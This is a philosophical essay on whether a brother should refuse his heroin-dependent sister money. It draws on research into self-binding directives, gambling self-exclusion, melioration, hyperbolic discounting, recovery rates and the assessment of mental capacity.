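Many people with bipolar disorder favour self-binding directives. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a 2017 online survey that the charity Bipolar UK had sent to its mailing list. Of 932 people who said they had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought a self-binding statement was definitely or probably a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it.

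The researchers also analysed the reasons 565 of them gave. Among the supporters, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. They described a clear shift, often one they had been through several times, and many thought the right to decide belonged to their well self. One person who already had such an arrangement with mental health staff wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Avoiding harm was a much less common reason. Past compulsion didn't seem to reduce support, since 36% of supporters had been detained under mental health law at least once, compared with 25% of opponents.

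Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 40% said that their thinking when unwell could still be valid. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one of them wrote. Another enjoyed being manic, got important things done while manic, and feared that a psychiatrist would press for a directive covering mania as well as depression. About half of the opponents had practical worries, such as a directive going out of date.

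The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6% of the mailing list completed it, mostly well-educated white British women, and people who already liked planning ahead were more likely to reply. Respondents also read, at the start of the question, that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. However, Scholten and colleagues later compared studies of patients, professionals and others in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and also found that most participants took a positive view. Participants worried mainly about practical matters, including pressure from relatives or doctors while the patient is writing the directive, and rarely raised the philosophers' question of whether the past self may bind the present one.

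Most people in the British survey seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once they had lost the capacity to decide. Their support therefore doesn't extend to a directive that overrides someone who still has it, as Dana may on Tuesday.

### Gambling bans that people choose

Self-exclusion from gambling is closer to what Dana asks of Leo. Since January 2019, people in Sweden have been able to sign up to Spelpaus, a national service that bars them from every licensed gambling operator in the country. *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling* explains that they choose a period of one, three or six months or a year, which ends automatically unless they extend it.

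Under Spelpaus, operators decline the gambler's bets, but nobody takes his money away or locks him in, and he can still gamble with anyone who will accept his bets. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* reports a 2020 survey in which 38% of those who had excluded themselves said they had gambled anyway. Håkansson and Komzia (2023) note in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* that people typically do this on foreign websites that the ban doesn't cover.

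It is unclear how well such bans work. *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level*, which pools earlier reviews, finds that people who exclude themselves generally report benefits, such as better family relations and less depression. But the reviews differ on whether these people gamble less, and the studies can't establish what caused the improvement. People who sign up have already decided to do something about their gambling, and might have cut down without a ban.

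Not everyone signs up for their own sake. *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* reports that some interviewees had used Spelpaus to prove to others that they were willing to stop. Leo should bear in mind that if Dana gave her Sunday instruction at the end of a long family argument, with their mother in tears, Dana may have been trying to end the argument.

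### Why the earlier wish should win

When a person's earlier and later wishes conflict, the later one seems to have the better claim, because she holds it now and will have to live with the result. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 academic articles, of which 38 defended the directives as promoting autonomy and 26 raised the concern that they diminish it. Fifteen said it was a problem to assume that the past self's wishes take priority.

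The simplest reason to prefer the earlier wish is that the person was in a better state to decide. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, extend this reason to patients who would still pass a test of competence. They focus on what they call spiralling, the period when someone with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or an addiction is sliding towards a relapse. Competence comes in degrees, they argue, so a patient can be competent on both occasions but less so on the second. Alternatively, we could keep a single threshold for competence but raise it when a patient wants to overturn a careful directive. If Dana is in withdrawal on Tuesday, either approach favours what she said on Sunday. Neither approach supports the young nobleman's earlier wish, because his older self may be the better judge.

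Standing and Lawlor also ask which decision better fits the things that give the person's life meaning. This helps if Dana cares about the same things on both days but loses sight of them on Tuesday, though not if a person's values have changed. The nobleman finds meaning in socialism at twenty-five and perhaps in leaving the estate to his children at fifty, so we would first have to decide whether to use his earlier or later values.

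Their most persuasive argument is that the restriction can be temporary. A considerate crew could tell Ulysses that once they are out of earshot, he is free to turn round and visit the Sirens. If he still wants to go, he has really changed his mind. Similarly, Leo can refuse on Tuesday and tell Dana that she can cancel the arrangement on a day when she isn't craving heroin. She may have a miserable night, which is a real drawback, but she keeps her authority over the arrangement. This also answers the objection in some of the reviewed articles that a directive resembles the slavery contracts Mill thought void, since someone who sells himself into slavery can't cancel later.

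Dana also differs from the nobleman in that she knows on Sunday what she'll be like on Tuesday. She has been through hundreds of such evenings, so when she asks Leo to refuse her, she knows what she will say and how much she'll mean it. Her instruction takes the later wish into account. Many of the bipolar patients in the British survey had likewise come out of earlier episodes and seen what they did during them. The young nobleman is guessing what he'll be like at fifty, and he has decided in advance that any change will be corruption.

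Leo also needs less justification than a psychiatrist, who may have to hold a patient in hospital against her will to follow a directive. Leo only declines, as a Swedish bookmaker does, and Dana can still look for the money elsewhere. If she had also asked him to lock her in, he would need much better evidence that she meant it and that she was in no state to change her mind. Wolters Kluwer's *Consenting for treatment in advance to reduce leaving the hospital* (2021) describes a proposed directive that falls between declining to help and confinement. Addicted patients would consent beforehand to life-saving care even if they later refuse it, since they are more likely than others to leave hospital against medical advice.

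People can also bind themselves in advance to choices their helpers dislike. The survey respondent who enjoyed mania might write a directive, while well, asking doctors not to intervene in her manic episodes. Dana might tell Leo on a calm Sunday that if he ever finds her in withdrawal, he should give her the money even if she talks about quitting, because she always says that when she's sick and never means it. Leo could still refuse, since the money is his. But if he would follow only the instruction to say no, he is relying on his own opinion of heroin rather than on Dana's authority.

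## What it means to be stuck in a harmful local optimum

People who know someone like Dana often say she is stuck. If they are right, Leo has a reason to do something other than hand over the money and hope things go well, though it isn't obvious what he should do.

A local optimum is a state that every small change makes worse, although a better state exists further away. Someone who types with two fingers is in one. She'd be faster if she learned to touch-type, but she'd be slower for the first few weeks, so she goes back to two fingers whenever she has a letter to finish.

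To say that Dana is stuck in this way is to claim three things:

1. Some other life open to her would be better by her own standards.
2. Each small step towards it looks worse to her than staying where she is.
3. She is unlikely to get there on her own.

Leo could be right about one of these and wrong about the rest. If Dana wouldn't prefer life without heroin even after trying it, he can't say that she is stuck, only that he dislikes how she lives. If she would prefer it but will probably stop within a few years anyway, he has less reason to risk her housing to make her stop sooner. And if each step toward stopping looks worse to her, he needs to know whether it really is worse. If it is, pointing out the benefits of stopping won't remove the obstacle.

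### Choosing whatever pays more now

People may get stuck by following a habit that looks sensible. In *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), the psychologist Herrnstein describes melioration, the habit of choosing whichever option is more rewarding now while ignoring how the choice changes later rewards. He imagines someone who can have caviar or hamburger for supper every night, regardless of price. If she picks caviar whenever she expects it to taste even slightly better, she'll end up eating so much that it tastes no better than hamburger, and she'll have lost a treat.

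Heroin can do more damage than caviar because it also makes the alternatives worse. Suppose that each day Dana either uses heroin or does something else, such as working or seeing friends. If x is the share of her last ten days on which she used, a day with heroin is worth 10 − 6x to her and a day without it is worth 8 − 6x. These numbers are invented for illustration. The 6x represents tolerance, debt, poor health and lost friends, which make both kinds of day worse the more she has used recently.

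Whatever x is, heroin gives Dana 2 more today than the alternative. If she meliorates, she uses every day, x rises to 1, and she gets 4 a day. If she never used, x would be 0 and she'd get 8 a day.

Her mistake is using heroin every day even though each day's use loses her more than it gains. It brings her an extra 2 that day, but it also adds a tenth to x for each of the next ten days, which lowers each of them by 0.6, or 6 altogether.

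Herrnstein describes an experiment with much the same structure. Seventeen volunteers had ten minutes to press either of two keys as often as they could, earning a few cents per press. After key 1, the next turn always came two seconds sooner than after key 2. But the more often someone had pressed key 1 in the last ten turns, the longer they waited after either key. Someone who pressed only key 2 would wait four seconds each time, and someone who pressed only key 1 would wait six. All but one of the volunteers pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and none found the best strategy.

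Economists who heard about such experiments complained to Herrnstein that the set-up was too confusing for people to show how rational they are. He replied that few everyday decisions are simpler. That's a fair reply for habits people form without noticing, such as overwork, but it's less convincing for Dana. Unlike the volunteers, who didn't know how the keys worked, she has a good idea after six years of how heroin affects the following week.

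However, knowing the better strategy may not be enough to make people follow it. In later experiments, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (*Utility Maximization and Melioration*, 1993) found that telling people how to earn the most only partly stopped them from meliorating, or choosing whichever option paid more at the moment. People also did worse when each choice affected more of the later ones, which is discouraging because using heroin can affect someone's life for years.

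The same researchers admit that melioration is "clearly inadequate" as a general theory of human choice. People consider later effects when they avoid drugs for fear of addiction, or skip lunch to enjoy dinner. The evidence from animals is also mixed. In one experiment, pigeons that started close to the best strategy drifted away from it over several weeks and lost more than a third of their food. In another, pigeons ended up between meliorating and getting the most food they could.

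The researchers therefore suggest asking how much weight someone gives to the later effects of a choice, from 0 for a pure meliorator to 1 for someone who counts them in full. In Dana's case the later cost is 6 and the immediate gain is 2, so she'll use heroin and end up at 4 even if she gives the later cost some weight, as long as that weight is less than a third.

### What a refusal does to the payoffs

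If Dana meliorates, she uses heroin on days when it is more rewarding than the alternative. Leo can try to change that by making heroin less attractive or the rest of her life more attractive.

| What changes | Heroin pays | The alternative pays | What Dana does | Where she settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 − 6x | 8 − 6x | Uses | 4 |
| Heroin pays 1 less | 9 − 6x | 8 − 6x | Uses | 3 |
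| Heroin pays 3 less | 7 − 6x | 8 − 6x | Abstains | 8 |
| Both pay 3 less | 7 − 6x | 5 − 6x | Uses | 1 |
| The alternative pays 1 more | 10 − 6x | 9 − 6x | Uses | 4 |
| The alternative pays 3 more | 10 − 6x | 11 − 6x | Abstains | 11 |

If Leo refuses her the 200 dollars, getting heroin will take her more effort, cause her more worry or leave her owing favours. If a neighbour will lend her the money in ten minutes, his refusal may lower heroin's payoff by only 1, so she keeps using and is slightly worse off. If nobody else will lend it and she'd have to steal, his refusal may lower the payoff by 3, and the alternative then has the higher payoff. Even so, her payoff on the first day without heroin is only 2, because ten days of heavy use still count against her. It then rises by 0.6 a day and reaches 8 after ten days.

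Refusing Dana the rent is more likely to resemble the row in which both payoffs fall by 3. Sleeping outdoors makes a day with heroin worse, but it also makes a day without heroin worse, because it is harder to hold a job, see friends or sleep off a bad night. If Leo withdrew his support altogether, Dana would have as much reason as before to prefer heroin on any given day, and she'd settle at a payoff of 1 instead of 4. It could be even worse if homelessness spoiled the days without heroin more than the days with it.

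Heyman (1996) states in *Resolving the contradictions of addiction* that how often people do something depends on its value relative to the alternatives. Dana could therefore use more heroin while enjoying it less if everything else in her life got worse faster.

In a later article in *Addiction*, the psychologist Heyman (2013) models someone with an activity that gets better the more she does it and that the drug doesn't undermine. Her drug use stays moderate even if she thinks only about the immediate choice. Heyman also complains that calling addiction a disease shields drug users from the consequences of their choices. But in his own model, consequences reduce drug use only if they lower the value of the drug more than the value of the alternatives.

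The table also shows that penalties are riskier than rewards if Leo misjudges how much is needed. If he makes heroin only slightly less attractive, Dana ends up at 3, but if he makes the rest of her life only slightly more attractive, say by inviting her to supper on Fridays, she stays at 4. Researchers have since tested ways for families to combine penalties and rewards. The all-or-nothing results come from using two parallel lines. In Herrnstein's own model of addiction the lines cross, so a small tax on the drug or a small bonus for the alternative moves the person a little way towards using less.

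In Herrnstein's model, the best life includes occasional drug use, but at that level the drug is so much more enjoyable than anything else that a meliorator soon takes more. Total abstinence is worse than occasional use but better than addiction, so a person can gain just by losing the option of taking the drug. This is awkward for anyone who opposes paternalism, and hard to explain if people always choose what is best for them. It gives a weak paternalist a reason to remove the option, though it doesn't settle whether Leo has any right to do so.

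Leo could also try to change how Dana sees the choice. Heyman imagines a host who keeps offering a guest brandy. Each time, one more glass seems better than none, so the guest accepts until he is too drunk to go on. If he considered the whole evening, and the family who will disown him if he comes home drunk again, he'd refuse the first glass. Leo might ask Dana what she wants the next month to look like instead of arguing about tonight. This takes little effort to try, but Heyman notes that experimenters usually have to take special steps, such as adding signals that show how each choice affects the next, to get people or animals to consider a series of choices as a whole.

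### When the next step really is worse

Someone who meliorates isn't at a true local optimum. In the example, a day without heroin leaves Dana worse off by 2 that day, but it adds 0.6 to each of the next ten days, so she has made up the loss by the fourth. If she settled into using on nine days out of ten, she'd average 4.4 a day instead of 4. Using every day is the worst pattern available to her, and any lasting reduction would make her better off. She keeps using every day because she compares only today's heroin with today's alternative.

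Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, says that persistent drug use reflects a local optimum. He means that the drug is the best choice if we consider only what each option is worth right now. Every small reduction in drug use could still be good for the person.

Withdrawal can create a local optimum in the stricter sense. After a day without heroin Dana is ill, and if she then uses again, she may have suffered for nothing. Suppose, again for illustration, that her welfare is 5 a week now, would be 2 a week during six weeks of withdrawal, and would be 8 a week afterwards. She loses 3 a week for six weeks and then gains 3 a week, so after six good weeks she has recovered the loss, and from then on she is better off overall.

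If half of such attempts fail and return her to 5, she'll need two attempts on average. Over those two attempts she loses 36, which takes twelve good weeks to recover. This assumes that a failed attempt lasts the full six weeks and that she keeps trying until one works.

Herrnstein compares this kind of obstacle to standing knee-deep in the sea on a hot day. A bather knows she'd feel much better after a few seconds under water, but she dreads those seconds so much that she may walk back up the hot beach.

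The number of attempts varies widely between people. *What Is Recovery?* describes an American survey of adults who had overcome a serious drink or drug problem. They had made an average of 5.4 serious attempts, though a few people with very many attempts raised that figure. The median was two, and the most common answer was one. Even at 5.4 attempts, Dana would recover her losses after about 32 good weeks. But everyone in the survey had eventually succeeded, so we can't use their answers to estimate how many attempts someone makes if she never succeeds.

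The example also leaves out the possibility that Dana dies. *Recovery from opioid use on a neuropsychoanalytic service* quotes Nora Volkow, the director of the American National Institute on Drug Abuse, who advises against treating opioid addiction by supervised withdrawal alone. Most patients relapse, and their risk of overdose is particularly high because they have lost their tolerance. So a failed attempt might kill Dana instead of returning her to 5. If Leo pushed her to stop suddenly while alone in a flat, he might be wrong to think that the worst outcome was another six miserable weeks.

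A helper can narrow the gap by making the present worse or by making withdrawal more bearable. If Leo could reduce Dana's present welfare from 5 to 3 without affecting anything else, she would lose only 6 in total by going through withdrawal. But if she still didn't attempt it, he'd have made her life worse for no benefit. If he instead raised her welfare during the weeks of withdrawal from 2 to 4, perhaps by paying for a warm room and staying with her, she would also lose only 6, and she'd be no worse off if she decided against it.

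Taking away all his support would again achieve nothing. If her present life, the withdrawal and the life afterwards all became worse by 3, her total loss during withdrawal would still be 18 and her weekly gain afterwards would still be 3. She'd have to go through the same withdrawal from a worse starting point, possibly without a bed.

### The addict who has done the sums

Some economists deny that people like Dana are making a mistake. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy describe an addict who foresees how taking a drug today will affect her later. Past use lowers her overall welfare but makes the drug more attractive compared with going without. She knows this, adds up the benefits and harms over her lifetime, giving less weight to later ones, and chooses the plan with the highest total. Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often unhappy, but they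 think stopping them would make them even unhappier.

If they are right about Dana, no available life is better by her own standards, and Leo's refusal just makes her poorer.

One difficulty is that Dana would have to be extraordinarily impatient. In the withdrawal example, if she were sure of succeeding, she would have to discount the future by more than about 12% a week to prefer staying on heroin. If she expected half of her attempts to fail, about 7% would be enough. People sometimes seem this impatient when the delay is a week, but not when it is a year. Herrnstein asks people to imagine winning a lottery that pays either 100 dollars tomorrow or 115 dollars a week later, and a fair number take the 100 dollars. Somebody who consistently discounted at 15% a week would also prefer 100 dollars tomorrow to 140,000 dollars in a year, but nobody he asks does.

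The theory is also hard to test. If people plan ahead in this way, they should smoke less today when they expect cigarette prices to rise. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman reported in 1994 that American cigarette sales fitted the theory. But when Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the same method to other goods in 2004, it seemed to show that people were rationally addicted to milk, eggs and oranges.

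Rational choice theorists can also explain any behaviour by assuming that the person wanted the result. Herrnstein is right to object to this, because if every choice shows what is best for the chooser by her own standards, nobody can be stuck. Leo can't show that Dana would prefer another life just by pointing to her health, and an economist can't show that she wouldn't just by pointing to her heroin use. Both would do better to ask her on several occasions, and to find out what she thought of any months when she wasn't using.

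### Changing one's mind as the moment approaches

In a third version of the lottery, the choice is between 100 dollars in 52 weeks and 115 dollars in 53. Most of the people who took 100 dollars tomorrow over 115 dollars a week later now choose the 115 dollars. A steady discount rate can't explain the switch, because the extra wait is a week in both cases.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie attributes such reversals to hyperbolic discounting. The value people place on a reward rises steeply as it gets close, so they can temporarily prefer a smaller reward that comes sooner. In one common formula, a reward worth A that is D days away has a present value of A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience.

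Suppose k is 1, heroin on Tuesday night is worth 3 to Dana, and feeling well on Thursday, which she will only do if she doesn't use, is worth 8. On Sunday she values the heroin at 3/3 = 1 and the good Thursday at 8/5 = 1.6, so she plans to abstain. By Tuesday night the heroin is worth 3 and the good Thursday only 8/3, or about 2.7, so she asks Leo for 200 dollars.

Ainslie (2017) doesn't regard this as an error of reasoning. He compares it to a visual illusion that persists after we have understood it.

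If Dana's problem were melioration, she would only be overlooking the later effects of heroin, and Leo might help by explaining them. If Ainslie is right, she could agree with every word on Tuesday and still want the money, so Leo should talk to her on Sunday, when both rewards are still some way off. Ainslie's account also makes sense of her self-binding directive.

A refusal might work just by causing a delay. If Dana can't get heroin until Wednesday, on Tuesday night it is worth only 1.5 to her, less than the good Thursday. On Wednesday it is worth 3 again, but by then the good Thursday is worth 4. So Leo could change her choice by refusing the lift, even if she could easily get there the next day. In practice, withdrawal will have made her want heroin more by Wednesday, so the delay is more likely to help someone who uses occasionally than someone who uses daily.

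### Heroin as a distraction

*Slack matters more than any outcome*, an essay by Valentine on the web forum LessWrong, begins with what the person is trying to escape, whereas the previous accounts begin with the drug's attractions. It uses "addiction" for a pattern in which an unwelcome experience keeps coming back and some behaviour distracts the person from it for a while without addressing its cause. Each time the experience returns, the distraction is a little more tempting, until the person turns to it automatically. A mild example is someone who drinks coffee whenever caffeine withdrawal gives her a headache.

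Suppose Dana takes heroin because she can't bear to be alone with her thoughts at night. Leo may be assuming that her welfare will rise to 8 after withdrawal. But if the thoughts are still there, it might only reach 4, and going back to heroin at 5 would then be an improvement by her own standards. Refusing her the money would take away the distraction and leave her with the thoughts. A better life might still be possible, but she would need help with those thoughts before quitting heroin could lead to it.

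Valentine's essay defines a word and gives examples, so it isn't evidence that most addiction works like this, though some other evidence fits. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* (Marel, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) followed 615 heroin users in Sydney and found that those with major depression had about twice the odds of having used heroin in the past month. This can't show which came first, since heroin can also make people depressed. Withdrawal is also an unwelcome experience of this kind, whatever Dana was trying to escape six years ago.

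### How many people get out

Most people with an addiction don't stay in it until a helper intervenes, so "stuck" is not a fair description of addiction in general. Using an American survey of more than 42,000 adults, Heyman estimates that half of those who become dependent on cocaine stop using it at a clinically significant level within four years, compared with six years for cannabis and sixteen for alcohol. Only 16% of the people dependent at the time of the survey were in treatment, including self-help groups, so most of those who stopped must have done so without it.

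Their reasons for quitting included money, fear of prison, and a wish to be a better parent or to make their own parents proud. Heyman also finds that the proportion who quit each year stays roughly constant, however long they have been dependent. He infers that longer exposure to a drug doesn't make it harder to quit. But people grow older, get jobs and have children during those years, which could offset any damage the drug does to their ability to quit.

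Surveys of this kind may miss the people who are worst off, because they are harder to find, less willing to answer, or dead. Heyman thinks there are too few of them to change the overall pattern. Even in his figures, about 5% of the cocaine users were still dependent well into their forties, and more than 15% of the alcoholics were still drinking heavily well into their sixties.

"Stopped" can also mean several things. *Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence* (Dawson, Grant and colleagues, 2006) studied 4,422 Americans who had once been dependent on alcohol and found that only a quarter were still dependent in the past year. But another 27% were only in partial remission, meaning they still had some symptoms, according to *Advances in Alcoholism Treatment*. About a quarter of the whole group had ever had treatment.

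These figures count against a strict version of melioration, which implies that someone who always picks the more rewarding option at the moment should never stop using if her options don't change. Heyman answers that people stop when their options change or when they start weighing their choices over a longer period, and that they relapse when they return to considering one choice at a time. This is plausible, and in one experiment current and former heavy drug users were more likely to meliorate than other people. But unless we can tell how someone is looking at her choices before she quits or relapses, the theory can explain either result afterward.

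Heroin seems harder to quit without treatment than other drugs. *The UK National Recovery Survey* (Day, Manitsa and colleagues, 2024) cites American studies in which the rate of recovery from dependence without assistance was 57% for cannabis, 25% for alcohol and 10% for heroin.

When Marel and colleagues first interviewed 615 heroin users in Sydney, they had been using for nearly ten years on average, and 98% were dependent. Eighteen to twenty years later, 14.5% of the people the researchers could interview were still dependent, with most of the improvement coming in the first eleven years. But all of them had received treatment at some point, with a median of six episodes, so they aren't examples of people quitting by themselves. And 109 of the original 615 had died, nearly twice as many as the researchers found still dependent.

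A study of people who inject drugs in Edinburgh, *Factors affecting repeated cessations of injecting drug use and relapses*, cites an even worse figure from Baltimore, where 86% of the periods in which people stopped injecting or injected only occasionally ended in relapse within five years. This figure counts breaks, not people, so it is consistent with the evidence that many people eventually stop. If each break independently had a 14% chance of lasting, someone who took ten breaks would have a 78% chance that at least one would last. Leo may have watched Dana fail four times and concluded that she can't stop, but we'd expect many people who later succeed to fail that often first. However, she could die during one of the relapses.

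In the British survey, about half of the people who had overcome a drink or drug problem had done so without treatment, self-help groups or other organised support. Massachusetts General Hospital reported a similar share in the United States in 2017. Day and colleagues point out that studies of people who have already recovered produce the highest rates of recovery without treatment. Respondents to the British survey also decided what counted as a problem, so some had probably never been dependent. The odds of having used organised help were about three times as high for people whose main problem was with opioids as for those whose main problem was with alcohol.

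Day and colleagues add that people who recover without assistance may still have support from family, friends and coworkers, and that this support plays a crucial part. For example, a survey would count a woman as having recovered without help if she stopped using heroin without seeing a doctor or going to a meeting, even if her brother was paying for the room she lived in.

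## When to trust the helper's judgement

Leo could be wrong about how stuck Dana is and about what a refusal would do to her. If he often misjudges her, he will sometimes withhold help that would have done her good, even if his reasons for declining are sound in principle.

### Mill on what outsiders know

Mill thought outsiders judge other people's lives badly. He wrote that the most ordinary person has means of knowledge about his own feelings and circumstances "immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. People who overrule him have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false. Mill thought that even when the presumptions are true, people who see the case only from outside are as likely as not to misapply them. For example, it may be true that people who use heroin do better away from others who use it. Leo could apply this to Dana and refuse to pay for a room in a shared house, without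 knowing that the housemate who also uses heroin is the only person who would call an ambulance for her.

Dworkin, reviewing the philosopher Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that Mill said each person cares most about his own well-being and knows his own feelings and circumstances best, but never called people the best judges of their own interests. Dana could know exactly how withdrawal feels and still misjudge what another year of heroin will do to her.

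Mill was also thinking mainly of the public, which he accused of treating its own distaste as knowledge of what is good for people. He wrote that other people's interest in someone's well-being is trifling compared with the person's own, but he made an exception for strong personal attachment. Leo has that attachment, and he has watched Dana for six years.

Mill also thought that when we have a low opinion of someone, we may prefer others to that person in handing out optional favours, except favours that would help the person improve. So he would let Leo refuse Dana the 200 dollars, but perhaps not the fare to a clinic. Mill's argument from knowledge is against compelling Dana, but it should also make Leo hesitate before he declines, since he can misjudge what to withhold as easily as what to forbid.

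### Advice that worked for someone else

Knowing someone well can make an adviser overconfident. Yudkowsky describes how in his LessWrong essay *Beware of Other-Optimizing*. Someone reads nineteen web pages of advice about things like dieting or saving money. Most of it doesn't seem worth considering, and the two tips he tries both fail. The twentieth piece of advice works, so when a friend has the same trouble, he recommends only that one. But it is no more likely to work for the friend than any of the others.

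A board member at Yudkowsky's institute once told him that he didn't need a pay rise to keep up with inflation, because he could save on food with an online coupon service. His girlfriend tried it and gave up after a couple of weeks. If he'd read the same tip on a blog, he would probably have ignored it, but he believed it because a friend had told him in a confident voice.

Yudkowsky thinks we underestimate how much other people differ from us, including in skills and luck we haven't noticed we have. Suppose Leo gave up smoking by throwing his cigarettes in the bin one Friday. He may credit his willpower and forget that he had just moved in with a non-smoker. If Dana tries the same thing with heroin and fails, he'll be tempted to conclude she isn't trying. Yudkowsky particularly warns that when a method takes willpower, its failure looks like laziness, and the adviser starts to apply pressure.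 He says advisers should be willing to take no for an answer, especially if they hold something the other person needs. He adds that they shouldn't be reassured if nobody complains, because people may be afraid to. One reader replied that he had done better by asking questions and letting the other person decide.

Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about remedies. Leo could be right that heroin is ruining Dana without knowing how she might stop using it. He doesn't need to know what would help her if he declines only because he wants no part in the harm. But if he declines because he expects his refusal to do her good, he is predicting what works for Dana, and Yudkowsky's warning applies.

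### The case from cognitive bias

People can know their own circumstances and still reason badly about them. Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* that the state should sometimes remove bad options, for instance by banning cigarettes, because psychologists and behavioural economists have found so many errors in how people pursue their own goals.

Conly begins with a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it's a sports drink. If she told him what it was and he didn't believe her, she would still grab his arm. She thinks many ordinary choices are essentially the same. Smokers have heard the warnings and typically wish they had never started, yet about a fifth of American adults smoked when she wrote. In her view they "sort of know" the danger but don't imagine it vividly enough to act on it, so more information won't help. She is a weak paternalist because she wants to help people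 reach their own goals, though she is willing to use force.

Her argument gives Leo only limited support, because she wants laws and doesn't recommend that individuals interfere with each other. She trusts governments partly because people judge a course of action better when its rewards don't tempt them. Leo has that advantage over Dana, since he doesn't want heroin. But he may want to stop worrying, or to have been right all along, and those wishes can distort his judgement too.

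In a newspaper article, Conly attributes people's errors to "our shared cognitive inheritance" rather than to bad character. If so, Leo is prone to them too. Harvard Law School's *In Defense of Paternalism* (2013) mentions a survey in which 80% of drivers thought themselves safer and more skilful than the median driver, so at least 30% of those surveyed were mistaken. People who overrate their driving may also overrate their insight into a sister. *Paternalism and Psychology*, an economics paper, presents models in which such errors strengthen the case for private over public decisions, because people can reduce their errors when they have the time and incentive to learn more. Dana has a stronger incentive than any official, though she has very little time when she's in withdrawal.

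The philosopher Jason Hanna defends paternalism more directly. According to Cohen's review of his book *In Our Best Interest*, Hanna thinks there is always a reason to intervene if doing so would advance the person's interests. He thinks the intervention is permissible if it serves her best interest overall and wrongs nobody else. In his view, many complaints about paternalism are really complaints about doing it badly. If American drug laws systematically disadvantage people of colour, for example, that is an argument against how legislators and police have designed and applied those laws, not against restricting drugs for the user's own good.

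Hanna can therefore accept everything Mill says about ignorant outsiders and reply that ignorant interference usually fails to serve the person's interest. But Leo can act only on what he believes is best for Dana. He can learn from Hanna's principle what would justify an intervention, but he still has to work out whether this one qualifies.

### Errors of fact and disagreements of value

Leo should trust his judgement more on some subjects than on others. Conly says that the man with the antifreeze wouldn't want it once he accepted the facts. So Leo can ask whether believing some fact would change Dana's mind. If she thinks tonight's heroin is the usual strength and a test finds fentanyl in it, he can show her the result. She can check it for herself, so she doesn't need to defer to his judgement.

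Other people know the danger and accept it. Dworkin lists cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility, pregnant women who risk death for the chance of a healthy baby, and Justice Jackson, who ignored warnings that he would die sooner if he kept working. A doctor can tell these people how much longer they would probably live if they chose differently, but she has no special knowledge of how much those years should matter to them compared with a child or a career. Dworkin thinks such cases are a serious problem for Conly, whose examples tend to assume that people put health first, though he doesn't say that interference would clearly be wrong in all of them.

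Dana's disagreement with Leo probably involves both facts and values. She might say that five years with heroin would be worth more to her than thirty without it. Leo can challenge her estimate of how long she'll live and remind her that she enjoyed the spring when she wasn't using. If she accepts both points and still prefers the five years, he has no errors left to correct. She might instead say that she'll use only at weekends from now on. Neither of them can prove what she'll do, but she has made the same promise before, and Leo may remember the results better than she does.

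Conly's remark about people who "sort of know" the danger is true of many smokers, and it makes the two kinds of disagreement harder to separate. But if Leo decides that Dana can't have grasped the danger because she still wants heroin, he is assuming that no informed person could disagree with him.

### When the choice is the only evidence

People make the same mistake about mental capacity. Leo might reason that nobody in her right mind would choose heroin, so Dana isn't in her right mind and he can disregard her choice. This is circular, because his evidence that she lacks capacity is the choice he wants to dismiss. He also wouldn't question her capacity if she made a choice he agreed with, such as asking for a lift to a clinic.

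Doctors quite often used to assume that patients lacked capacity if they turned down a treatment the doctors thought beneficial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* now requires doctors to assume that a patient has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. An unwise decision alone isn't enough to establish a lack of capacity, though it can be a good reason to check. Under a section of the Act that the Legal Action Group reproduces, a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions about a person's capacity isn't enough on its own either.

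To avoid the circle, clinicians try to test how a patient decides and ignore what she decides. Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, describes the dominant model, which requires four abilities:

1. The patient can reach a choice and communicate it.
2. She understands the relevant facts and can put them in her own words.
3. She appreciates her situation, which usually just means believing that the facts apply to her.
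4. She can reason well enough to compare the possible outcomes in the light of what she cares about.

The standards are set low so that most adults pass. If patients had to appreciate how each future would feel, too many would fail, because most people are bad at predicting that. Dana would probably pass if she could say that heroin might kill her tonight, believed it, and explained that she would rather take the risk than be sick.

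Clinicians often fail to notice incapacity. *Decisional Capacity* (Vig, 2024) cites a review in which 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity and clinicians recognised this in only 42% of cases. Leo has no training in assessing capacity, and he can't easily give his sister a structured interview on the doorstep.

Hawkins thinks some patients also pass the model's test for capacity when they shouldn't. Her invented patient Donna is a visual artist in her fifties with diabetes and many close friends. She calmly accepts the amputation of her second leg. Straight after the operation, she refuses antibiotics and all other treatment except comfort care. Her husband has just told her he is leaving. Donna understands her options and knows she may die, so the assessor finds that she has capacity. She gets an infection and dies within days. Another patient, Terence, has had anorexia for two years.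 He knows he is ill and may starve, but he says he would rather die than gain weight, and he also passes.

Charles Culver and Bernard Gert think that assessors should sometimes consider the choice itself, and ask how most reasonable people would judge it. This approach might have saved Donna. But it could also lead assessors to overrule a patient who stops dialysis because she finds life on it unbearable, if most people would put up with it. The majority would then decide how much suffering is too much, which is what Mill feared.

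Hawkins proposes a narrower exception. A patient with all four abilities should still count as incompetent to make a particular decision if, and only if, there is good evidence that she is making a serious mistake about her own welfare and she has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Neither a bad choice nor a diagnosis would be enough by itself. Assessors would judge her welfare by what she finds meaningful or painful. Several trained people would have to agree, and if they couldn't, the decision would remain hers.

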